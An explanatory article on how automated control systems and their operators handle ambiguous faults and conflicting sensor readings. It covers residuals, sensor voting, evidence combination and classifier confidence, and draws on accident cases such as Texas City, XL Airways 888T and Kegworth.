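# Showing operators uncertain faults and conflicting sensor readings in automated control systems

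## What is an ambiguous sensor or fault state?

An automated control system is in an ambiguous state when the available readings fit more than one explanation and those explanations call for different actions. A sudden pressure drop on an oil pipeline may mean that the pipe has burst, or only that a pocket of vapour has formed inside it. Such states arise in aircraft, power stations, refineries and water networks, where computers handle most of the moment-to-moment control and people supervise them. Displays influence what these operators do next, and acting on the wrong explanation can do more damage than the original fault.

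### The control loop and its operator

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the United States standards institute NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of automated control systems. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the target an operator or engineer has chosen, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, carries out the command, which changes the process. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others.

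The operator supervises the loop from a control room or cockpit, adjusts set points and can take manual control. Most of what the operator knows about the process comes from sensors. When a value leaves its permitted range, an alarm draws attention to it. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the International Society of Automation's definition of an alarm: an audible or visible means of indicating an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. An alarm can meet this definition without indicating which response is right.

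Engineers divide the handling of a fault into steps. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one property of a system from its acceptable condition. Fault detection establishes that a fault is present, and when. Isolation then determines the fault's kind and location, and identification determines its size and behaviour over time. The glossary groups isolation and identification under diagnosis. Choosing an action is a further step, and it sometimes needs no diagnosis. If every candidate cause calls for an immediate shutdown, the operator can shut down first and look for the cause later. Such a state is not ambiguous in the sense used here, even though the operator is uncertain about the cause.

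A sensor fault makes the reading wrong, though the equipment it measures may be sound. A process fault is a problem in the equipment or the process itself, and the reading may be right. (Stuck valves and other actuator faults, which some authors list separately, count here as process faults.) The consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates, in *Probabilistic vs. Deterministic Models*, calls telling the two apart "usually the hardest problem of all", and adds that in the process industries some sensors are less reliable than the equipment they monitor. In its example of an industrial cookie oven, the actual temperature burns the cookies, but the baker sees only the observed temperature. A high reading may come from a hot oven, a biased thermometer or a thermometer stuck at a high value.

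### A tank with three sensors

For example, a water tank might have a flow meter F1 on the inflow pipe, a flow meter F2 on the outflow pipe and a level sensor L1, whose reading the control system converts into litres. The plant is supposed to pass 10 litres a minute through the tank. Both meters show that rate, so the level should hold steady, but the L1 reading falls by 2 litres a minute.

The flow meters imply a change of zero, but L1 shows a change of minus 2 litres a minute. This difference is a residual, the gap between a measured value and the value that other measurements or a model imply. It is enough to detect that something is wrong. If only one thing has gone wrong, four explanations fit, and the right response depends on which one is true. The last column of the table shows the result of a natural response to a falling level, opening the inflow valve to add another 2 litres a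 minute.

| Explanation | True flows, litres a minute | Action that fits | Result of adding 2 to the inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | 10 in, 10 out, 2 escaping | Isolate the tank and find the hole | The level holds and the extra water replaces what escapes |
| F1 reads 2 too high | 8 in, 10 out | Add 2 to the inflow, recalibrate F1 | The level holds, as it should |
| F2 reads 2 too low | 10 in, 12 out | Cut the outflow by 2, recalibrate F2 | The level holds, but 12 still go downstream |
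| L1 drifts downwards | 10 in, 10 out | Leave the flows alone, replace L1 | The reading holds while the tank fills and finally overflows |

Adding water is right in one of the four rows and a wrong intervention in the other three. A wrong intervention is an action, or a failure to act, that would suit a different fault from the one present. The level reading stops falling in all four rows, so the operator sees the same reassuring reading whether adding water was right or wrong.

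Automatic level control doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Suppose a controller adjusts the inflow valve to keep L1 at its set point. It will open the valve until L1 holds steady, with F1 reading 12 and F2 reading 10. The symptom now appears in the flows instead of the level, but the residual is still 2 and all four explanations still fit. If L1 is faulty, the controller is now overfilling the tank without any operator action.

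Tanks are a common test case in research on diagnosis. For example, *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) uses a simulation of two connected tanks that can develop leaks, clogged outflow pipes and sensor faults. Something similar happened at a real plant on 23 March 2005, when operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours while none flowed out. The level transmitter, which covered only a five-foot span near the bottom and was out of calibration, showed a slow decline from 97 to 78 per cent of its range. At 1:04 p.m., sixteen minutes before a vapour cloud exploded, it indicated a level of 7.9 feet when the liquid was actually at 158 feet.

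The board operator had expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the reading looked plausible. A separate high-level alarm that should have sounded hours earlier had failed, and he took its silence as confirmation. The plant had flow measurements that contradicted the level reading, but the control system displayed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. Whether a state is ambiguous therefore depends on which readings the operator can compare, as well as on which sensors the plant has.

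### Four sources of ambiguity

**Redundant sensors that disagree.** If the tank has a second level sensor, L2, that holds steady while L1 falls, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. With three sensors, software can compare the readings and drop the outlier, which is called voting. *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) explains that a failed aircraft sensor may keep sending plausible numbers, and that a majority vote can go wrong when several sensors suffer the same problem, known as a common-cause failure. Designers can add a check on whether each reading makes physical sense, as Boeing did in its revised angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX.

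**One reading can fit several faults**, as in the tank example. In the pipeline studied in *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014), no residual could be made to respond to only one fault, and one residual departs from zero under four different fault scenarios. Water networks raise the same difficulty. *Simultaneous Detectability of Process and Sensor Faults* (2020) has to reformulate the mathematical problem of detecting leaks because the sensors may also be faulty.

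A simpler form of the ambiguity can occur in an aircraft. In August 2001 the crew of Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, noticed a fuel imbalance at 05:33 and diverted towards the Azores at 05:45, according to the Portuguese investigators' report, GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion*. According to the FAA's summary, *Airbus A330-243*, the right engine began leaking fuel one hour and seven minutes before the diversion, so the leak was about 55 minutes old when the crew noticed the imbalance. They treated it as an imbalance and fed fuel into the leak, as AVweb reported in *Official Report*. The investigators faulted the crew's procedures, but also found that the aircraft's monitoring system gave no "clear, unambiguous indication" of a leak. They called for a warning whenever the fuel used and the fuel left on board begin to differ from their expected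 values, according to FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew*. That warning would use the same sort of residual as the tank's.

**A display may show a command instead of the actual state.** Suppose the operator tells the tank's outflow valve to close and the screen changes to "closed" as soon as the command goes out. If the valve has stuck half open, the operator sees the level falling while the screen shows the valve as closed, and may start looking for a leak. The best-known case is the control-room light at Three Mile Island in 1979, which went out when the relief valve received its signal to close, although the valve had stayed open. The CSB records that operators at Texas City tried twice in the weeks before the explosion to move a vent valve from the control board, and they noticed that it did not respond. A screen that displayed only their command would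 have given them no reason to suspect a fault.

**Some diagnoses are only probable.** According to Greg Stanley and Associates, the observable variables sometimes cannot distinguish between the candidate faults, so software can only list several possible causes, ideally in order of likelihood. An operator who picks the most likely cause can still be badly wrong. Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 and released about 3.2 million litres. Canada's National Energy Board found that the Edmonton control centre had wrongly attributed the alarms to column separation, the vapour pocket mentioned earlier.

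That was not a foolish guess. Line 6B had gone through three column separations in the preceding twelve months, according to Inside Climate News, in *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, and the pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz told the outlet that leak-detection alarms are false 99 times out of 100. His figure sounds more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, but it will do to show why the likeliest cause does not settle the action. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm means a real leak, *L* the cost of pumping on into a leak and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice on average when

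*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *S*.

If the probability of a leak, *p*, is 0.01, the operator should stop if a leak would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop. A large spill may well be that bad, in which case the operator should act on the less likely explanation. This would result in 99 needless stops for each useful one, which few operators would tolerate for long.

Enbridge had a similar incident in March 1991, when its Line 3 ruptured. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in The Tyee (2012), control-centre staff attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company adopted a ten-minute limit as a result, but staff still restarted Line 6B in 2010.

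### Who settles the ambiguity

Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, distinguishes three ways an automated system can respond to a problem. It can check values against limits and raise an alarm for the operator. It can trigger a protective action automatically when the process becomes dangerous. Or it can compute symptoms from several measurements, diagnose the fault and decide on a countermeasure. Isermann considers limit checks simple and reliable, but they react only after a fairly large change and usually don't provide an in-depth diagnosis.

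NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing that some processes demand, which favours automatic action, but also that most safety-critical operations need human oversight. An ambiguous state makes it harder for a designer to reconcile these needs, because the control system may not have enough evidence to select the right action and the operator may not have time to decide.

For the tank, the designer could have the software resolve the ambiguity automatically. If level sensors of this type drift far more often than tanks leak, the software could ignore L1 and control the tank using the flow meters. This is quick and spares the operator an alarm, but if the tank does leak, it will run dry without one. Alternatively, the designer could show the three readings and the residual on one screen and rely on the operator to find the cause before the level becomes a problem.

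Or the software could close both valves, list the four explanations and ask the operator to send someone to look at the tank. With the valves closed, the tank's level holds if either flow meter is wrong or L1 is drifting, but a leaking tank keeps draining until somebody gets there. The plant also loses production in the meantime.

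## Why can a machine often not tell which part has failed?

Diagnostic software faces the same four explanations for the tank as the operator does, and it usually starts from the same residual:

*r* = F1 − F2 − (rate of change of volume, from L1)

For the tank's readings, *r* = 10 − 10 − (−2) = 2. A leak produces this value because water leaves the tank without passing a meter. The value is also 2 if F1 reads 2 too high, because the sum includes water that never came in, or if F2 reads 2 too low, because the sum omits water that flowed out. A downward drift in L1 can produce the same value because the sum then includes a fall in volume that never happened.

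The general form shows why the four explanations are so hard to separate. Let *e* stand for a sensor's error, positive when a meter reads too high or when the L1 reading rises too fast. Then

*r* = leak − *e*(L1) + *e*(F1) − *e*(F2).

The sensors supply only one number, the residual, which depends on four unknowns, the leak and the errors in the three sensors. Even a faster computer or a better program can't tell a leak of 2 from an error of 2 in F1, because both produce the same readings. The sign of the residual helps a little. A leak can only take water out, so a residual of −2 would rule out a leak and leave the three sensors as possible causes.

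### What a second level sensor adds

Suppose the plant fits a second level sensor, L2. The software can now calculate the flow balance separately with each level sensor and compare the two sensors' readings. In the table below, 1 means that a residual departs from zero and 0 means that it doesn't.

| Fault | Balance with L1 | Balance with L2 | L1 against L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
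| F1 is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F2 is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 is wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A fault in L1 gives the pattern 1, 0, 1, which no other row shares. Engineers call such a fault isolable, meaning that the available evidence can distinguish it from every other fault under consideration. A fault in L2 is isolable too. The leak and a fault in either flow meter all give the pattern 1, 1, 0, so they form an ambiguity group, a set of faults that the installed sensors cannot distinguish.

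L2 is therefore useful because it keeps the software from treating a drifting level sensor as a leak and overfilling the tank. But more level sensors would not split the ambiguity group, because each would respond in the same way to all three faults. The plant needs a measurement that responds to some of the faults and not to others. A second meter on the inflow pipe would single out F1, and one on the outflow pipe would single out F2. A moisture detector under the tank would detect the leak directly and would probably cost less, but it would not distinguish F1 from F2.

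Whether that matters depends on what the operator can do. If F1 is wrong, the right response is to add 2 litres a minute to the inflow, and if F2 is wrong, it is to cut the outflow by 2. But either action holds the level steady in both cases. If the plant can tolerate any downstream flow between 8 and 12 litres a minute, the operator can take either action until someone recalibrates the meters, and the money for two more flow meters is better spent elsewhere.

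Designers can work out how well a set of sensors would diagnose failures before they buy it. Misra's *Sensor-Based Diagnosis of Dynamical Systems* describes a software tool that calculates this from a model of how failures spread through a system. One of its measures, distinguishability, is the size of the ambiguity sets (groups of possible faults that the sensors can't tell apart) that remain after a given observation time. An engineer can also specify how small these sets must be, and the tool will propose where to put the sensors.

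Misra's measure includes a time limit because an operator can tell some faults apart by waiting. Water escapes through a hole near the bottom of a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth. A leak of 2 litres a minute therefore slows to 1 when the depth has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, whereas a flow meter with a fixed error of 2 litres a minute keeps the residual at 2. Few operators would let three quarters of a tank drain to tell these faults apart. Closing both valves is quicker, since the faulty meter would then show water flowing through a closed pipe.

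Real residuals are also noisy, so software needs a threshold for how far from zero counts as a 1. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations, the residual for a tank with no faults will cross it on 0.27 per cent of readings. At one reading a second, that is about 233 false crossings a day. Engineers can raise the threshold or average over a longer period, but then the software misses small leaks or detects them later.

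Noise can also produce a pattern that fits no row of the table, such as 1, 0, 0. *Qualitative Event-Based Fault Isolation under Uncertain Observations* proposes keeping several interpretations of each observation, each with a probability. For the tank, 1, 0, 0 is one misreading away from the pattern for a leak, an F1 fault, an F2 fault, an L1 fault or no fault, and three misreadings away from the pattern for an L2 fault. If each residual independently has a 5 per cent chance of landing on the wrong side of its threshold, the pattern is 361 times as likely under any of the first five explanations as under an L2 fault. The software can drop L2 but can't narrow the other five to one. In the paper's experiments on an electrical power testbed, this approach isolated faults better when some observations were wrong.

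### Voting and common-cause failure

The fault table also assumes that only one thing has gone wrong. If L1 and L2 both drift downwards by 2 litres a minute, they agree with each other but disagree with the flow meters. This gives the pattern 1, 1, 0, the same as for a leak, so someone looks for a leak in an intact tank.

Voting depends on a similar assumption, that the sensors fail independently. Suppose three sensors measure the same angle and read 4, 4 and 11 degrees. The majority and the median are both 4, so the software discards the 11. If the sensors do fail independently, this is probably the right choice. When each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong on a given flight, the chance that two are wrong is about three in a million, and two unrelated faults would rarely produce the same number.

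But sensors of the same make, on the same aircraft and in the same weather, don't fail independently. Suppose one failure in twenty has a cause that also affects the other sensors, such as ice or a maintenance error. The chance of such a common-cause failure is then 50 in a million, about 17 times the chance of two independent failures.

Freezing is a particularly difficult common cause to detect. An angle-of-attack sensor has a small vane outside the fuselage that lines up with the airflow, and the computers use its position to work out how close the wing is to stalling. If two of three vanes freeze during steady cruise, both stop at the angle they were correctly measuring, so their readings still match and stay within the normal range. When the aircraft slows down and its true angle rises to 11 degrees, the only working sensor becomes the outlier, and the voting system rejects its reading.

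A common cause is easier to detect when it makes the sensors disagree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated an incident in which blocked drain holes let water collect in an airliner's airspeed probes. All three systems gave wrong airspeeds, but at various times during the take-off and climb. The crew did not notice, but the aircraft's monitoring detected the problem, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

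### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010) is the French investigators' final report on an Airbus A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The lease required the flight to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand.

Three days before the accident, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, according to extracts from the report in Albright (2016). Water got into two of the three sensors. Heaters warm the vanes but not the insides of the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Between 15:04 and 15:06 UTC, at about 32,000 feet, the water froze and the two vanes stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning because the vanes had stopped at almost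 the same time and angle.

The aircraft did have one residual that reflected the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned since. The two figures drifted apart, and a cockpit display unit showed the message CHECK GW, for gross weight. Military & Aerospace Electronics calls this kind of check virtual redundancy, because it uses the relationships between different measurements in place of another sensor. The crew did not notice the message. If they had, it would have directed their attention to the weight. A wrong take-off weight entered before departure could have caused the same discrepancy, so they would have needed other evidence to suspect the sensors.

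About 40 minutes after the vanes froze, the crew set out to demonstrate the A320's stall protection by slowing down until the computers intervened. This protection relied on the angle of attack, and with the sensors frozen, the computers could not detect that the angle was rising. The marks on the speed scale that showed when the protection should act were also wrong. The computers calculated them from the frozen angle, so they fell in proportion to the airspeed. A mark at 70 per cent of the airspeed, for example, would show 112 knots at 160 and 70 knots at 100, so the aircraft could slow to a stall without reaching it.

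The stall warning sounded at 15:45:05, at 2,910 feet and 99 knots, triggered by the third sensor, which was still working. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. The thrust and the stabiliser together forced the nose up to 57 degrees, and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

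The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. Two of the BEA's investigators, David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, also point to the crew's lack of training for such flights, a programme borrowed from Airbus's customer acceptance manual, and weak regulation of flights without paying passengers. The manual specified 14,000 feet for the low-speed check, which would have given the crew far more height to recover. The crew slowed down to test the protection and were relying on it to work. On an ordinary flight, the frozen sensors would still have disabled it, but the crew would have had no reason to fly slowly enough to need it.

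### How computers rejected a working sensor

Six years later, another Airbus, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), reports that two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb, at recorded values of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The computers compared the three sensors by majority vote and rejected the one that was still working.

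The angle at which the stall protection acts falls as the aircraft flies faster. Near 31,000 feet it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the angle the computers were using. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain levelled off at about 27,000 feet and then had to keep pulling back on the sidestick to stay there.

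The A321's flight control computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed from it by too much. When two readings match and one differs, the odd one is always twice as far from the average as each of the others. If two frozen sensors read 4 degrees and the working one reads 11, the average is 6.3, so the frozen sensors are 2.3 degrees away from it and the working one is 4.7. The working sensor therefore crosses the threshold first, whatever the threshold is. The computers rejected the third sensor's data about a minute after the descent began, although *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* notes that this sensor was not frozen.

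The rejection then misled the people trying to find the fault, because the failure message, "PH6 AOA3", pointed to the third sensor. Technicians on the ground suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off the air data unit attached to that sensor. At 08:36 the crew switched it off, which changed nothing, and they turned it back on. After looking at all three values, the technicians wrote at 08:52 that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit at 08:59 and the controls returned to normal, 54 minutes after the computers had rejected the third sensor, which was working correctly.

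Airbus's interim procedure was for the crew to switch off two of the three air data units, which puts the flight controls into a mode without this protection. The crew did not have to decide which sensor was right. The European regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory through an emergency directive within five weeks of the incident. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), on replacing angle-of-attack sensors, later superseded that directive.

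### Combining evidence that conflicts

A vote treats every source alike and returns one answer. In Dempster-Shafer theory, one of the best-known of the more elaborate methods, each source distributes a total of 1, called mass, over possible causes or sets of causes. This suits ambiguity groups well because a source can assign mass to a whole group without dividing it among the members. For example, a program that receives the pattern 1, 1, 0 can give a mass of 0.9 to the set "leak, F1 or F2". If it gives the remaining 0.1 to the leak alone, the probability of a leak is between 0.1 and 1, and the probability of an F1 fault is between 0 and 0.9.

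Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to what the two causes or sets of causes share. If they share nothing, the rule discards the product. Finally, it scales up the remaining masses so that they total 1.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised an example in which this fails badly. Suppose one program assigns 0.99 to A, a leak, and 0.01 to C, a fault in F2. Another assigns 0.99 to B, a drift in L1, and 0.01 to C.

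| | Second source: B, 0.99 | Second source: C, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: A, 0.99** | 0.9801, discarded | 0.0099, discarded |
| **First source: C, 0.01** | 0.0099, discarded | 0.0001, credited to C |

The discarded products add up to 0.9999, which is the conflict between the sources. The rule scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1, so the result is certainty that F2 has failed, although each program rated this as very unlikely.

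The rule's answer is correct if both programs are perfectly reliable. The first program gave B no mass, which amounts to calling it impossible, and the second did the same for A, so C is the only cause left. But no diagnostic program is reliable enough to rule out a drifting sensor completely. If each program lowers its 0.99 to 0.98 and gives the spare 0.01 to "any cause", the rule returns 0.49 for the leak, 0.49 for L1 and only 0.015 for F2. Such a small change in the inputs shouldn't turn a certainty into an unlikely cause, and a designer who uses the rule has to watch for it.

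An operator who sees only the result cannot notice the problem. Suppose instead that both programs assign 0.99 to F2, and that one assigns the remaining 0.01 to A and the other to B. Dempster's rule again returns F2 with certainty. The conflict is now about 0.02 instead of 0.9999, but the screen would show the same diagnosis with the same confidence. The operator therefore needs to know the size of the conflict, which the rescaling removes.

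Some variants of the rule keep the conflict instead of discarding it. *A Novel Human-Machine Interface Framework for Improved System Performance and Conflict Resolution*, by Li and Vachtsevanos, uses Ronald Yager's version, which moves the conflict to "any cause". In Zadeh's example this gives C a mass of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 for "any cause", which fairly describes what the two programs have established. The paper applies the method to disagreements between a helicopter pilot and an automated health monitor about a cracked bearing. In its simulation, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability was 0.25 for the pilot's estimate, 0.08 for the monitor's and 0.06 for the two combined. The narrower gap makes the combined estimate more precise but doesn't show that it is correct.

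In *Managing Conflict in System Diagnosis*, Sheppard and Simpson (1998) add an "unanticipated result" to the list of possible faults. Its support rises whenever a test contradicts every fault that the software currently favours, and falls with each test that causes no contradiction. They also found that their version of Dempster-Shafer gave recent tests more weight, so the same results in a different order could lead to a different diagnosis. To avoid this, they adapted an older method, certainty factors, where order makes no difference. In the adapted method, they judge the conflict between two test results by comparing the faults that each supports. If a moisture detector supports only a leak and a self-test supports only an L1 fault, the conflict is complete because the results have no fault in common.

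Sheppard and Simpson argue that a conflict can only come from an error in a test, several faults at once, or a wrong or incomplete model of the system. Each casts doubt on the list of single faults the software chooses from. An operator who sees a large conflict therefore has reason to repeat a measurement or look for a second fault before acting on the fault at the top of the list.

A high conflict figure can mean that the sources contradict each other or that neither points clearly to one fault. For example, if two programs both spread their mass evenly over the same five faults, they agree completely, but Dempster's rule gives a conflict of 0.8 because most of the products pair different faults. The operator would have to see what each source supports to tell these cases apart.

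### Faults that are not on the list

Many newer diagnostic programs learn from examples instead of using a table of residuals. Engineers collect or simulate readings for each fault, label them with the cause and train a classifier to predict the label. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody would have written into a table, but it cannot split an ambiguity group. If leaks, F1 faults and F2 faults produce identical readings, the classifier receives the same input with different labels and can at best reproduce their proportions in the training data. With 80 leaks, 10 F1 faults and 10 F2 faults in the training set, it will output "leak, 80 per cent" every time. If an engineer generated the training set in a simulator, that figure reflects how many leaks the engineer chose to simulate, not how often tanks leak.

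An ordinary classifier can also choose only among the faults in its training data. Suppose someone leaves a hose running into the tank. The level rises although the flow meters balance, so the residual is negative. Only sensor errors produced a negative residual in the training data, so the classifier reports a sensor fault. An operator who believes this diagnosis will ignore the rising level, and the tank could overflow.

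The percentage a classifier gives with its answer does not reliably warn operators that a reading is unlike its training data. A typical classifier gives each fault a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and −1 become 76, 10, 10 and 4 per cent. In a simple linear classifier, a reading three times as extreme can triple every score, to 6, 0, 0 and −3, and the leading fault then gets 99.5 per cent. The classifier may therefore report more confidence the further a reading lies from anything in its training data. Adding an "other" category helps only with the examples that someone thought to put in it.

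A safer method is to check, for each known fault separately, whether the new reading would be unusual for that fault. Conformal prediction does this and can return several candidates or none. Suppose the plant has records of 99 past cases of each fault, none of them used in training. The software gives every case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the typical readings for that fault. It scores the new reading the same way and counts how many past cases were at least as strange. If only two of the 99 past leaks were at least as strange, the leak gets a value of (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. The software then lists every fault whose value is above a chosen limit, say 0.10.

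For the original tank readings, the values might be 0.45 for the leak, 0.52 for F1 and 0.38 for F2. L1 might get only 0.02, because L2 now contradicts it. The operator sees a list of the first three causes, which is the ambiguity group from the fault table. For the hose, every value might be 0.01, so the list is empty and the software can report an unknown fault. If new faults arise under the same conditions as the recorded ones, the true cause will be missing from the list at most 10 per cent of the time, so a known fault will seldom appear as an unknown one. The method does not guarantee a similar limit on how often it will fail to recognise an unknown fault.

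It also needs records of past faults, and serious faults are rare. With eight past leaks, the lowest value a leak can get is 1/9, or 0.11. A limit of 0.10 could never exclude a leak, so the list could never be empty. That errs on the safe side, but an operator who sees "leak" on every list will soon stop reading it.

No method of this kind can flag a new fault whose readings look normal. On Flight 888T, the two frozen sensors showed 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are ordinary values for an A320 in cruise, so a program that checked each reading against past flights would have accepted both. To find the fault, it would have had to check whether the vanes still moved as the aircraft slowed, or investigate the weight discrepancy behind the CHECK GW message.

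## How do operators come to act on the wrong part?

An operator who sees a tank's level falling can look for the cause in two ways, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen called symptomatic and topographic search. In symptomatic search, the operator matches the symptom to a fault that has produced it before. If the level fell last winter because of a leaking drain valve, the operator sends someone to look at the drain valve. In topographic search, the operator traces the system part by part, checking whether what goes into each part agrees with what comes out, until they find one where it doesn't.

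Matching symptoms to remembered faults is quick and needs little understanding of the plant. It fails when the fault is new to the operator, or when several faults share a symptom and the operator recalls only the most familiar one. For example, Enbridge's control-room staff attributed the alarms from a burst pipe to column separation, a condition they were familiar with.

Tracing can find a fault that nobody has met before, but it takes time and often means disturbing the plant, for example by closing both of the tank's valves. It also requires readings at enough points along the path and an operator who understands how the parts connect. An operator who is wrong about the connections can reason correctly and still identify the wrong part.

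Abbott's *Fault Diagnosis* describes Draphys, a NASA program for diagnosing faults in aircraft engines and hydraulics. Draphys is part of a two-stage scheme. The first stage associates symptoms with known faults, and the second reasons from a model of how the parts are connected and how a fault would spread. The two methods work well together. Abbott's project also asked whether pilots misdiagnose faults because they lack knowledge or because they apply it badly. In the first experiment, the researchers could use a person's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works, to predict how that person would diagnose a fault.

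### British Midland at Kegworth, 1989

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 with 126 people on board was climbing out of Heathrow for Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The official British account is Trimble (1990), *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*. At 20:05:05 the aircraft began to shudder and the crew smelled burning. The crew got no warning light or sound, but the flight recorder data show that the two engines were behaving very differently.

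| Reading | Left engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Fluctuated for 22 seconds, falling from 99 to as low as 74 per cent | Steady |
| Exhaust gas temperature | Rose from 780 to 900°C | Steady |
| Fuel flow | Low and fluctuating | Steady |
| Vibration | At the top of the scale for about three minutes | Normal |

The crew could have located the fault from the cockpit instruments. The commander looked at them but later said he got no clear indication of the source. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and his understanding of the air conditioning led him to suspect the right engine.

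The crew traced the smoke using a mistaken understanding of the air system. Both engines supplied air to the passenger cabin, but the left engine also supplied the flight deck directly through a separate branch. The only other air reaching the flight deck was a little mixed air used to adjust the temperature, so smoke there pointed to the left engine.

The commander asked which engine it was, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the shuddering began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine. The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments.

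The crew disengaged the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and closed the right throttle at almost the same moment. Within two seconds the shuddering stopped, and the aircraft, which had been rolling slowly to the left, came level. The damaged left engine had settled at a slightly lower fan speed, probably because the autothrottle was no longer adjusting its power. But the crew attributed the improvement to closing the right throttle.

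The commander ordered a shutdown, then held off because the engines seemed to be running normally. Radio calls took up much of the next minute and a half. The first officer shut down the right engine two minutes and seven seconds after the shuddering began, and the smell and smoke cleared. The commander said this finally convinced him.

The left engine's vibration reading was still at its maximum. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen fire or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that the trouble was in the right engine, some of these passengers were puzzled, but none told the crew. The three attendants said later that they had not heard him mention the right engine. The commander asked the flight service manager whether there had been smoke in the cabin, and the manager correctly said there had, but the smoke was consistent with a fault in either engine.

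About seven minutes after the blade broke, the commander began to review the symptoms with the first officer, but air traffic control interrupted him. The left engine ran at idle for most of the descent and gave little sign of damage. When the crew increased its power for the approach, the vibration returned to maximum. At 20:23:49, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the engine lost most of its thrust. The aircraft hit the ground beside the M1 motorway 54 seconds later, and 47 passengers died.

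The crew had a reversible way to test the commander's idea. The checklist for smoke in the air conditioning began with switching off a fan. If the smoke continued, the crew was to shut off the air supply from the right engine. If that made no difference, they were to restore it and shut off the supply from the left. This procedure is a topographic search, and it leaves both engines running. A crew that believes an engine is on fire may not think to start with this checklist. The test could also have misled them if the left engine had settled just as they shut off the right supply.

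### Why the first answer sticks

Fixation is holding on to a first explanation after new evidence goes against it. Each step can be reasonable given what the operator believes about the instruments, even though the behavior looks stubborn from outside.

Suppose a crew thinks the two engines are equally likely to be damaged. They throttle back the right one and the shuddering stops. They estimate this would happen 90 per cent of the time if the right engine were damaged and 10 per cent of the time if the left were, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that the right engine is at fault. Then one of them notices that the left engine's vibration gauge is at its maximum. If such a gauge reads maximum for 90 per cent of damaged engines and 1 per cent of sound ones, the reading multiplies the odds that the left engine is at fault by 90. Those odds are now 10 to 1, so the crew should reverse the diagnosis.

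But if the pilots believe that a sound engine's gauge will read maximum half the time when the whole aircraft shakes, the same reading shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.8, and the odds are still 5 to 1 that the right engine is the faulty one. The pilots have seen the evidence, weighed it correctly given what they believe, and explained it away.

The commander at Kegworth held roughly this belief. He told investigators that he rarely looked at vibration gauges because he thought them unreliable and prone to spurious readings. Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading. Trimble's history of the instrument shows how such a belief could arise. American regulators conceded when they made the gauges compulsory in 1974 that the detectors were less reliable than the engines they monitored. Early models often reacted to vibration from elsewhere, such as a rough runway, and aircraft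 operators removed them from several types of aircraft. The 737-400 had a newer system that filtered out vibration unrelated to the engine's rotating parts, but the commander's training had given it no special importance.

The other weak point in the calculation is the 10 per cent. If the crew had known that disengaging the autothrottle might stop a damaged left engine from shuddering, they would have made this figure much higher, and the end of the shuddering would have been weak evidence that the right engine was at fault. At 60 per cent, the odds that it was the right engine would have risen only from even to 3 to 2.

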